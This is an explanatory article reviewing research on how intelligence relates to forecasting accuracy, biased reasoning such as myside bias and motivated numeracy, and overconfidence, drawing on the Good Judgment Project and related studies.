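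The agency set 199 questions over the two years, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012 and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and answered 121 on average. They could revise their forecasts until a question closed.

Because of this freedom, someone could get a good average just by choosing easy questions. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised the Brier scores, comparing each person's score on a question with the scores of everyone else who answered it. A standardised score of −0.5 means the forecaster's error was half a standard deviation smaller than average. Lower scores are better, so traits associated with accuracy have a negative correlation with the score.

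The forecasters' average raw Brier score was 0.30, much better than the 0.53 they would have scored by spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Differences in accuracy between forecasters also persisted. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, the two groups' scores differed by more than half a standard deviation on average.

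After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They were clever, but not extraordinarily so. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary forecasters in the project scored higher than about 70% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and superforecasters higher than about 80%. So roughly 20% of the population could match a typical superforecaster on the tests, a much larger share than the 2% of forecasters who became superforecasters.

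### How much ability adds

Before each season, the forecasters took a set of tests. The intelligence measure combined Raven's matrices, which are abstract pattern puzzles, with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if all flowers have petals and roses have petals, does it follow that roses are flowers? The correct answer is no. A true-or-false quiz on current affairs measured political knowledge, and the forecasters also reported in a questionnaire how willing they were to reason against their own beliefs.

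| | Correlation with standardised Brier score |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Spending longer on a question | −0.30 |
| Intelligence | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

Intelligence predicted forecasting accuracy even among people with similar knowledge. Mellers and colleagues put intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork into one regression, and the five together correlated with accuracy at 0.43. With the other four held equal, people who were one standard deviation more intelligent had errors 0.18 standard deviations smaller on average. The corresponding figure for knowledge was 0.15. Open-mindedness did not significantly improve the prediction.

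The researchers assigned people to teams and training at random, so those two correlations reflect real effects on accuracy. Both effects were also large compared with that of ability. If about half the forecasters worked in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means that team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than people working alone. Intelligence had a simple correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, so one forecaster would have to be nearly three standard deviations more intelligent than another to have the same advantage. Team members could share their forecasts, so part of the team effect may come from copying.

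Adding how people behaved during the tournament raised the combined correlation with accuracy from 0.43 to 0.64, which increased the share of variation explained from 18% to 41%. These figures would be somewhat lower in a new group of forecasters, because the researchers fitted the regression to the same people whose accuracy it was explaining. The most useful predictor was how often someone updated their forecasts, partly because questions get easier to forecast as their closing dates approach, which benefits people who return to them.

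More intelligent forecasters also updated their forecasts more often, which explained about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy in the researchers' statistical model. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, updating no longer had an effect, as expected, but the link between intelligence and accuracy remained strong. This suggests that keenness was not the main reason more intelligent people did better.

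### Why the correlation may be too low

All the forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. They solved 8.6 of 12 pattern puzzles on average, while first-year students at the University of Toronto had solved 7.1. On the three original questions with tempting wrong answers, they did about as well as students at MIT. Scores in a group this able vary less than the general public's, which makes the correlation weaker (range restriction). If the public's scores spread 1.5 times as widely, the correlation of 0.22 would rise to about 0.32 in the general public.

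A later tournament gives some idea of how much this matters. In 2018 and 2019 the same agency ran a second contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied 326 volunteers from the first season and 547 paid online workers from the second, of whom only 11% had a bachelor's degree. Two of the tests appeared in both seasons:

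| | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number series | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Numeracy | 0.15 | 0.28 |

These are correlations with accuracy, so a positive value means that people with higher test scores forecast better. The tests predicted accuracy about twice as well among the paid workers as among the volunteers. But the workers answered 55 questions each on average, compared with 14 for the volunteers, so luck affected their accuracy scores less. Accuracy on one half of the questions correlated with accuracy on the other half at 0.54 for the workers and 0.36 for the volunteers. That difference in reliability would raise a correlation of 0.15 only to about 0.18. The rest of the gap probably came from other differences between the groups, most obviously a wider range of ability among the workers.

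Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, gathered results from many such studies and found that individual tests of fluid intelligence mostly had correlations of between 0.15 and 0.30 with forecasting accuracy. They also reanalysed four years of Good Judgment Project data from people who had worked alone, and found a correlation of 0.27 between accuracy and a combination of four tests. Neither advanced degrees nor self-rated expertise helped identify accurate forecasters. Conscientiousness, which predicts performance in ordinary jobs, was associated with slightly worse forecasts.

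### Does practice close the gap?

Expertise researchers disagree about whether reaching the top of a field takes exceptional ability, or whether practice matters more once someone is reasonably able. Mellers and colleagues saw that the tournament could help settle this. If practice makes up for differences in ability, intelligence should predict accuracy well at the start of the tournament and less well later.

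The correlation between pattern-puzzle scores and standardised Brier scores weakened from −0.22 over the first 50 questions to −0.10 over the last 50. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, and the results were similar when the first and last 30 or 40 questions were compared. Of two forecasters, the one with the higher puzzle score was more accurate about 57% of the time over the first 50 questions, but only about 53% of the time over the last 50.

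Practice is a plausible explanation for the drop, but not the only one. Everyone practised, so there was no unpractised group for comparison, and the early and late questions were about different events. The late questions might have depended more on luck, but luck would explain the whole drop only if it made the late scores about a fifth as reliable as the early ones, which is unlikely.

Between the two years, the project also dropped the arrangements that had worked less well and moved many of the people in them into teams or training. In a team, less able members can use what more able ones have found out, which would weaken the link between a person's own ability and accuracy. Forecasters may also have learned which questions to avoid. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score for it on the leaderboard, so forecasters could improve their results without getting any better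 at forecasting, by skipping questions on which they expected to do worse than average.

The forecasters were graduates who had volunteered to answer questions about foreign politics for two years, so the drop is not evidence that practice can replace ability in people generally. Ability may matter less among such people after some practice, but someone who struggles with percentages could practise for just as long and remain far behind.

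Another analysis of the project, *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), covered four years of tournaments and found that ability and practice contributed to accuracy largely independently of each other. It focused mainly on training, and found that less than an hour of instruction, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training.

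### Test scores against a track record

Anyone looking for good forecasters can test people or check their past accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu compared the two approaches. They measured volunteers' accuracy on the first 60 questions to close, used the next 64 to work out how best to predict accuracy, and checked the predictions against the last 64.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with later accuracy |
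|---|---|
| Traits such as intelligence, thinking style and knowledge | 0.22 |
| Past accuracy, simple average | 0.28 |
| Past accuracy, allowing for when each forecast was made | 0.36 |
| Past accuracy, also giving more weight to revealing questions | 0.41 |
| The last of these plus traits | 0.39 |

A forecast made the day before an election deserves less credit than an equally accurate one made three months earlier. Some questions also distinguish good forecasters from poor ones better than others do.

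Past accuracy predicted later accuracy better than the traits did, and adding the traits to the best measure of past accuracy didn't improve the prediction. With just 202 people in the comparison, though, only the most elaborate measure of past accuracy was significantly better than the traits. The evidence was stronger in the second season, when both measures that allowed for timing were significantly better.

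Intelligence can matter even when an ability test adds little to a track record, because the track record, like a test of job knowledge, already reflects ability. But a track record takes time to build, and an organisation that needs forecasters immediately may have only test scores to use. In this tournament, past performance became the better predictor after about 20 questions had closed.

An average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual's, and giving better forecasters more weight can improve it further. Test scores were also nearly as useful as past accuracy for setting these weights. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.271, which improved to 0.239 when people were weighted by their traits and to 0.238 with the best weights based on past accuracy.

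### A one-hour test

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues have since tried to measure forecasting ability directly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint first posted in 2024, describes a one-hour test that they claim explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Intelligence explained about 5% of the variance in the Good Judgment Project, so the claim needs a close look.

The test combines familiar reasoning puzzles with tasks that resemble parts of forecasting. One task checks for *Denominator Neglect*, the habit of looking at the number of winning tickets and ignoring the total number of tickets. A person might choose between a lottery with 1 winning ticket in 10 and one with 8 in 100. The second has more winning tickets but a worse chance of winning.

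Other tasks test sensitivity to base rates (how common something is to begin with) and Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose that countries of a certain kind have a coup in 2% of years. A particular sign of unrest appears before 80% of coups, but also in 10% of years without one. If the sign appears, the chance of a coup is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.14

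Many people would answer about 80%, because they forget how rare coups are. Their expected Brier score would be 1.11, which is worse than the 0.5 expected for someone who said 50% and the 0.24 for someone who said 14%. Habitually ignoring base rates can therefore make a forecaster much less accurate, however good she is at pattern puzzles.

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues report that these two skills predict accuracy even among people with the same scores on traditional intelligence tests. They take this as evidence that forecasting draws on specialised abilities. That is plausible, and it would help explain why a short course in probability works. But the result could also arise if the new tasks were just extra intelligence tests.

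To see why, suppose that accuracy depends only on general ability, with a correlation of 0.5, and that two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. In a regression that includes both tests, each gets a coefficient of 0.24. The second test improves the prediction although it measures nothing new, because it helps to correct the measurement error in the first. To show that a specialised ability also matters, researchers have to measure general ability well enough to rule out this explanation.

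The 75% figure also covers more than reasoning tasks. The test includes real forecasting questions, so it predicts accuracy partly because people who forecast well once tend to do so again. People answer these questions with a range of possible values for a future number, and the scoring allows for how much that number has moved in the past, as *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* describes. The test may take an hour, but these questions can't be scored until the answers are known, a month or more later. Other published figures are lower, at a little over 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone.

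Forecasting scores are partly luck, which limits how much of their variance any test can explain. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data from the Good Judgment Project, people's accuracy on one half of their questions correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half. Even a perfect measure of skill could explain only 74% of the variance in scores that noisy. To explain 75% of the variance, the researchers must have had more reliable scores or corrected for the noise.

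Still, if the cognitive tasks explain 40% of the variance, that would be a correlation of about 0.63, far above the 0.2 to 0.3 found in earlier studies. If independent researchers can reproduce this with new forecasters, reasoning ability matters much more to forecasting than the tournaments suggested, and the earlier tests were too short or too general to show it. The test is worse at identifying the very best forecasters. Two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who kept only the top quarter would turn away a third of them.

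### Predicting one's own survival

Tournament forecasters are mostly well-educated volunteers, but the economist Chris Dawson studied a much broader group in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025). He used a long-running survey of people over 50 in England, who took memory and reasoning tests and estimated their chances of living to a certain age. He compared their estimates with official life tables, which give the chance that a person of a given age and sex will reach that age. People in the bottom 2.5% for intelligence had errors more than twice as large as those in the top 2.5%.

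Everyone in the study had a good reason to care about the question, and they were far more varied than the forecasters in a tournament. But their answers were compared with life tables, which describe an average person. A 70-year-old man with severe heart disease may be right to say he has a 10% chance of reaching 85, yet his answer would be counted as a large error because the figure in the table is much higher. Dawson adjusted for health and lifestyle, which reduces this problem, but people know things about their bodies and families that no survey records. In a tournament, the organisers would instead wait to see who survived and give each person a Brier score.

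The question also tests whether people can express a belief as a percentage. Someone with a sensible idea of how long she will live may still answer 50% because she isn't sure what she is being asked. If people with low scores do this more often, part of the difference between the groups comes from how they answer rather than what they expect.

Dawson used a genetic method called Mendelian randomisation to investigate whether intelligence causes the greater accuracy. At conception, a child inherits a random selection of each parent's gene variants. Some variants are slightly more common in people who do well on intelligence tests or stay longer in education. If people who carry more of these variants also make smaller errors, that is hard to explain by something like an illness in old age that damages both test scores and judgement. The estimated effect of intelligence on the errors is the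 variants' effect on the errors divided by their effect on intelligence.

Dawson's genetic results support a causal effect only if the variants affect people's predictions through intelligence alone. That is a strong assumption, because the same variants are associated with education, income and health, any of which could make someone better at judging their own survival. Inheritance is also random only within a family. Parents who carry these variants may raise their children differently, and comparing unrelated people mixes the effects of upbringing with those of the variants. Comparing siblings would be more convincing.

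So the study is good evidence that less able people's answers about their survival are further from the statistics, but weaker evidence about why. The large gap isn't comparable with a correlation from a forecasting tournament, because Dawson's headline figure contrasts the two extremes of the population, where even a modest correlation would produce a clear difference.

### How well calibrated were the forecasters?

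The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) examined three years of the project's forecasts and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about three percentage points. Most of the excess was in the most confident forecasts. As events drew nearer, the forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

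People do much worse in laboratory studies of overprecision, but those studies ask for a range, while most tournament questions asked for the probability of an event. Unlike most people, the forecasters also saw their Brier scores throughout the tournament and could revise their forecasts, and many had training, which reduced their overconfidence further. Intelligence analysts often write that something "may" happen and never get a score for it, so they have much less chance to learn how sure they should be.

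The best forecasters were set apart more by discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't, than by calibration, because most forecasters were fairly well calibrated. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that good discrimination on one set of questions correlated at 0.57 with accuracy on another set, compared with 0.36 for good calibration. People whose first forecasts were closer to 0% or 100% also tended to discriminate better, and their calibration was hardly any worse.

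Forecasting tournaments may attract volunteers who know their limits. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu gave participants in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition a quiz on world affairs and asked how confident they were in each answer. The volunteers' average confidence was two percentage points higher than the share of answers they got right. Among the paid workers, who took a shorter version of the quiz, the gap was 15 points.

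## Does intelligence protect against biased reasoning?

Intelligence protects people against some biases and hardly at all against others. More intelligent people usually do better on reasoning problems that look like test questions. But in most studies they are about as prone as anyone else to myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West explain this by distinguishing the ability to reason well from the disposition to do it. People taking an intelligence test know they should try hard, so their scores reflect what they can do at their best. *Good judgment* (Yagudin, Grilo and Leech, 2023) points out that much thinking outside the test is automatic, so ability may go unused.

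### A bat and a ball

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, has three short questions designed to show this difference. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so b is 5 cents. Nearly everyone who gets this wrong could do the sum, but they gave the first answer that came to mind and didn't check it.

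Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that the test's three questions predicted how well people avoided a wide range of biases better than measures of cognitive ability did. In a regression that already included intelligence and thinking style, the test explained a further 11.2% of the variation in performance on the bias tasks.

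The test measures more than disposition, though. Its scores correlate with intelligence test scores at about 0.31 to 0.61, and some people may check their answer and still get it wrong. Suppressing a tempting answer may also be partly an ability. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 young adults tasks such as looking away from a flickering asterisk when the natural reaction is to look at it. People who did well on these tasks also tended to avoid biases.

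### Which biases shrink with ability

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, tested university students for many of the classic biases. They found that most of the biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability, though more able students tended to avoid a few.

| Bias | What people do | Smaller in more able students? |
|---|---|---|
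| Anchoring | Let an irrelevant number pull their estimate towards it | No |
| Framing | Choose differently when someone words the same facts differently | No |
| Sunk cost | Carry on with something because of what they have already spent | No |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it happened to turn out | No |
| Myside bias | Judge evidence in favour of what they already believe | No |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
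| Belief bias | Accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guess red 70% of the time when red comes up 70% of the time | Yes |

In the last example, someone who matches probabilities will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time.

How well intelligence protects against a bias depends largely on how researchers test for it. In one problem, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist. They then say which is more likely, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which is wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When people see both options together, those who are more able do better. In Burgoyne's study, scores on seven problems of this kind correlated at 0.39 with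 scores on pattern puzzles.

Researchers can also show each option to a different group and compare the groups' answers. Each participant then sees only one option, so nothing alerts the more intelligent ones to the contradiction. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, the Linda effect and several other classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in this kind of experiment. This design is also closer to ordinary life, where people usually see only one description of a choice.

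### Myside bias

Warnings seem to matter for myside bias too. In tests of belief bias, researchers might ask whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes. It does. Researchers instruct people to treat the premises as true, however absurd, and more able people are better at this.

Researchers studying myside bias usually give no such warning. In one study, Stanovich and West asked students to grade arguments about abortion that experts had judged about equally good. The students gave higher grades to arguments they agreed with, and the more able students were just as biased as the rest. Earlier, David Perkins and colleagues found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments on an issue, but that intelligence made much less difference to how many they thought of against their own side.

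Stanovich and West also told one group of students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The gap of 27 percentage points was as large among students of above-median ability as among the others.

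Some of that gap may not be bias, since a student might be reluctant to tell another country what to ban. But the researchers found the same pattern with real beliefs. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, for example, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept the risks of alcohol. The researchers examined 15 such issues and did not find a smaller bias among the more able students on any of them.

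Most of these studies used university students, so range restriction may have weakened the correlations. But range restriction can't reduce a strong correlation to zero, and several of these were almost exactly zero. So in the wider population, intelligence probably reduces myside bias only slightly, if at all, when nobody has warned people about the bias.

### Seeing one's own biases

More intelligent people don't seem to be better at noticing their biases either. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several biases to students and asked how prone they were to each one, and how prone other students were. People tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot.

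The researchers compared this gap with four measures. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* lists them as self-reported college admissions test scores, the Cognitive Reflection Test, and questionnaires on enjoyment of thinking and open-mindedness. On average, students who scored higher on any of these measures had a larger blind spot.

When the researchers tested the students for the actual biases, the more able students were generally no less biased than the others, so their ability did not justify rating themselves as less biased. Students with small blind spots were generally no less biased either.

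The study by West and colleagues was about how people see themselves. They wrote that most biases are either weaker in more able people or unrelated to ability. The journalist Jonah Lehrer wrongly presented the study as showing that smart people are more prone to bias.

### Motivated numeracy

Some researchers think high ability can make political bias worse, because a clever person is better at finding reasons to believe what suits them. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed each of them the results of an invented study. For some, it was a trial of a skin cream:

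| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream improved less often (75%, or 223 out of 298) than those who didn't (84%, or 107 out of 128). *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains that a common mistake is to compare 223 with 107 and ignore the totals, which makes the cream seem to work.

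Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime fell or rose in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the people in each version, which reversed the correct answer.

Overall, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. In the skin cream version, numerate people did better whatever their politics. In the handgun version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how many percentage points more likely people were to be correct if they had scored seven rather than three on the numeracy test.

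| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer doesn't suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 | +11 |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 | +3 |

Political disagreement was therefore greatest among the most numerate. People who scored seven on numeracy were 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among people who scored three, the gap was 25 points.

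Kahan and colleagues argue that reasoning in favour of one's own side is rational for the individual. One voter's mistake about gun control won't change the law, but he could lose his friends over an unwelcome opinion. He accepts the easy answer if it suits his side and looks harder if it doesn't. Numerate people are more likely to find the error when they look harder.

The evidence for the main claim was weaker than the sample size suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more, so the handgun version probably included about 55 such people.

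### Did the result replicate?

Most attempts to reproduce the result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one success by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results.

Some failed replications are not strong evidence against Kahan. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* had 746 participants, considerably fewer than planned, and asked about immigration. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no political bias, so there was none for numeracy to magnify. Kahan also objected that other teams had used small, unrepresentative samples. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on his website, questioned whether one of the earliest failed replications was convincing.

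Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and covered gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be correct when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer suited them or not (0.111 and 0.110 in their regressions). On gun control alone, the political gap was smaller among more numerate people, the opposite of Kahan's result, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

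Even the original pattern would not prove that people were protecting their political identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, argue that it could come from people's prior beliefs about the facts. Suppose a woman believes that handgun bans reduce crime, and a table seems to show the reverse. She may check the table again because the result seems unlikely, just as she would recheck a bathroom scale that showed she had lost 20 kilos overnight. If she is good with numbers, she is more likely to notice that she misread it. Someone who expected the bans to fail has less reason to check, even if neither of them cares what their friends think.

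Kahan's team randomly assigned which result people saw, but couldn't randomly assign their politics or their prior beliefs about whether gun bans work. In three studies, Tappin and colleagues therefore adjusted for prior beliefs. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but the researchers found no evidence that the effect was greater among better reasoners. The effect of prior beliefs was fairly consistently greater among better reasoners. Stagnaro and colleagues also looked for that pattern and didn't find it.

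The best evidence suggests that numerate people answer political questions more accurately, but that politics biases them about as much as it biases other people. This fits Stanovich and West's finding that cognitive ability hardly changes myside bias.

### Why larger sets of tests give a different answer

When researchers combine many reasoning tasks into one score, that score usually correlates strongly with intelligence. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested decision-making competence with a set of tasks that included resisting framing and sunk costs. Burgoyne and colleagues report that the total score correlated at 0.61 with scores on pattern puzzles. Even Stanovich's set of 20 rationality tests correlates at 0.695 with a short test of cognitive ability.

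One reason is measurement error. A person's score on a few trick questions depends heavily on luck, and this weakens its correlation with anything else. The observed correlation is roughly

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

where reliability runs from 0, for scores that are pure noise, to 1. If the true correlation is 0.5, a bias task with a reliability of 0.2 and an ability test with a reliability of 0.8 will correlate at only 0.2.

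In Burgoyne's data, the pattern puzzles had a reliability of 0.81. The last column gives each observed correlation divided by the square root in the formula, using this value.

| Task | Reliability | Observed correlation with pattern puzzles | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using base rates despite a stereotype | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Problems like Linda's | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Choosing which cards could disprove a rule | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

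Burgoyne and colleagues made a similar correction by estimating latent variables, which capture what several tests have in common without the error in each. Their latent variables for rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, which is strong but far enough below 1 to show that the two are different.

Their rationality variable was also narrower than its name suggests. It mostly measured reasoning with probabilities, since it reflected 74% of the variation in the Linda problems but only 11% in the card task. They left out a fourth task because people who did well on everything else did worse on it. In one question from that task, people estimated how likely a patient was to have skin cancer after a positive result from a very accurate test. The correct answer was 67%. Someone who guessed 50% would be 17 points out, while someone who read the question carefully but forgot how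 rare the cancer is might say 99.5% and be 32 points out. Scoring answers by their distance from the correct one may therefore give people who understand half the problem a worse score than people who guess.

The correlation of 0.54 doesn't contradict Stanovich and West, because none of the tasks in the study measured myside bias. Correcting for measurement error wouldn't raise a correlation of zero, because the correction only divides it by another number. Stanovich and West mostly tested whether people notice a bias without a warning, while the larger sets of tests mostly measure whether people can solve a problem they already know about, which intelligence helps with much more.

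Disposition may not explain the rest of the variation in rationality. In a 2008 study by West and colleagues, questionnaires about thinking style explained only another 3% of the variation beyond what admissions test scores explained. People may also differ in whether they have learned the rules of probability, or in how easily they become confident enough to stop thinking.

What tests of decision-making competence measure seems to matter outside the laboratory. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people with low scores reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even compared with people of similar fluid intelligence. Yagudin and colleagues found no such evidence for Stanovich's longer set of tests.

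## Are more intelligent people less overconfident?

More intelligent people are slightly less overconfident on average, but this depends on the kind of overconfidence. They tend to overestimate their own performance a little less, though not in every study. There is some evidence that they are less prone to overprecision (being too sure that their beliefs are accurate). The evidence on overplacement (ranking oneself too high among others) is contradictory. The difficulty of the task often affects overconfidence at least as much as differences between people do.

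### Hard tasks and easy tasks

People overestimate their scores on hard tasks but think others did better than them. For example, students gave themselves a 6% chance, on average, of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Experienced drivers tend to think they are better than average, while beginners think they are worse.

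Moore and Healy explain both patterns by assuming that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about other people's. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz and afterwards feels that she got 1. She knows this feeling could be wrong, so her best guess is a little higher than 1. The quiz was probably hard for everyone, but she knows less about how the others did, so her guess about them stays closer to 5. She overestimates her own score but overestimates theirs by more, so she thinks she did worse than they did.

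In Moore and Healy's model, a student's score is the quiz average plus her own skill or luck, and her feeling about the score is the true score plus an error. Call the variances of these three components vS, vL and vE. If she expected a score of m and feels that she got y, Bayes's rule gives these best guesses:

own score = m + (y − m) × (vS + vL) / (vS + vL + vE)

someone else's score = m + (y − m) × vS / (vS + vL + vE)

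The second fraction is smaller because her own skill or luck doesn't affect anyone else's score. If the variances are 6, 2 and 2, the fractions are 0.8 and 0.6. The table shows what happens when she expected 5 and her feeling is correct.

| | Everyone's true score | Guess at own score | Guess at others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quiz | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Easy quiz | 9 | 8.2 | 7.4 |

Nobody in this example is vain or modest. The errors come entirely from sensible guesses based on poor information.

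Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 people recruited at Carnegie Mellon University. Each person took 18 ten-question quizzes on subjects such as sport and geography. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned money for accurate estimates.

| Quiz | Average score | Average guess at own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
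|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Overplacement here is the lead people thought they had over the other person minus their actual lead. Participants learned both scores after every quiz, but these errors did not steadily shrink over the 18 rounds.

Participants were overprecise at every level of difficulty, which the theory does not explain. On average, they were about 90% sure that a score fell within a certain range, but it did so only 73% of the time. They did much better once they had some information. The score fell within the range 55% of the time when they guessed before seeing the quiz, and 86% when they guessed just after taking it.

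The theory also applies to differences in ability, because a quiz that is easy for one person may be hard for another. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) uses this to explain why overconfidence falls with ability. In its experiment, the least able third of participants were clearly the most overconfident at medium and high difficulty.

Suppose the quiz average is 5 and the variances are the same as before. A student who gets 9 will guess 8.2 for herself and 7.4 for the others, so she thinks she is 0.8 points ahead of them when she is really 4 ahead. A student who gets 1 will guess 1.8 for herself and 2.6 for the others, so she thinks she is 0.8 behind when she is 4 behind. The weaker student overestimates her score and ranks herself too high, while the stronger student underestimates her score and ranks herself too low. So even if everyone reasons equally well,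 abler people should show less overestimation and less overplacement than others who take the same quiz.

### When ability is measured on another test

Researchers who use one test to measure both ability and overconfidence will exaggerate the link between them. Overestimation is a person's guess at their score minus their actual score, so a student who gets three answers right by luck will look both more able and less overconfident. Researchers can avoid this by measuring ability on one test and overconfidence on another.

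Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, tested 520 United States Air Force recruits on vocabulary, general knowledge, visual ability and abstract reasoning. Each test had a multiple-choice version and an open-ended one, and after every answer the recruits said how sure they were. In the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for example, they got 39% of answers right but were 63% sure on average.

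Recruits who did better on the multiple-choice tests were less overconfident on those tests, with a correlation of −0.46. But multiple-choice scores had a correlation of only −0.13 with overconfidence on the open-ended tests, and open-ended scores had a correlation of −0.23 with overconfidence on the multiple-choice tests. So of two recruits, the one who did better on one set of tests was less overconfident on the other set only about 54 to 57% of the time.

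Comparing confidence in each answer with the share of right answers mixes overestimation with overprecision. *Cognitive Skills And Confidence* measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately. Participants estimated their scores and ranks on a test of pattern puzzles, and gave forecasts as ranges. The researcher measured their ability with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Ability made no difference to overestimation. People with higher scores on the reflection test overplaced themselves more, but their ranges were much better calibrated.

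The overplacement result is surprising because abler people should rank themselves too low if Moore and Healy are right. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports the opposite of the overplacement result. Its researchers measured people's skill at a task on separate trials, and found that skill correlated at −0.53 with how far people overrated themselves relative to others and at −0.42 with how far they overestimated their own performance. The results may differ because these researchers measured skill at the task itself. People who are good at reasoning in general may expect to beat others at a particular puzzle by more than they do, but nobody has established that this explains the conflict.

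### Is overconfidence a trait?

If ability explains so little, some people may be more confident than others whatever the task. Pallier and colleagues found good evidence of this. Recruits who were confident on one test tended to be confident on all the others, even when scores on one test were almost unrelated to scores on another. Confidence on one set of tests also predicted overconfidence on the other set (correlations of 0.35 and 0.55) much better than test scores did. But the recruits took all eight tests in about an hour and used nearly the same confidence scale each time, so some of this consistency may reflect a habit of marking high or low numbers.

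Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, tried to remove ability from the measurement. They showed people ten blurred images, each for a fraction of a second, and asked, for example, whether an image showed a chimpanzee or a baseball player. People then estimated how much better than chance they had done. They were right about six times in ten, but those who did better did not give higher estimates. Binnendyk and Pennycook argue that claiming to have done well on such a task shows a general tendency to be overconfident. People who gave higher estimates were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories and to say they had heard of things that don't exist.

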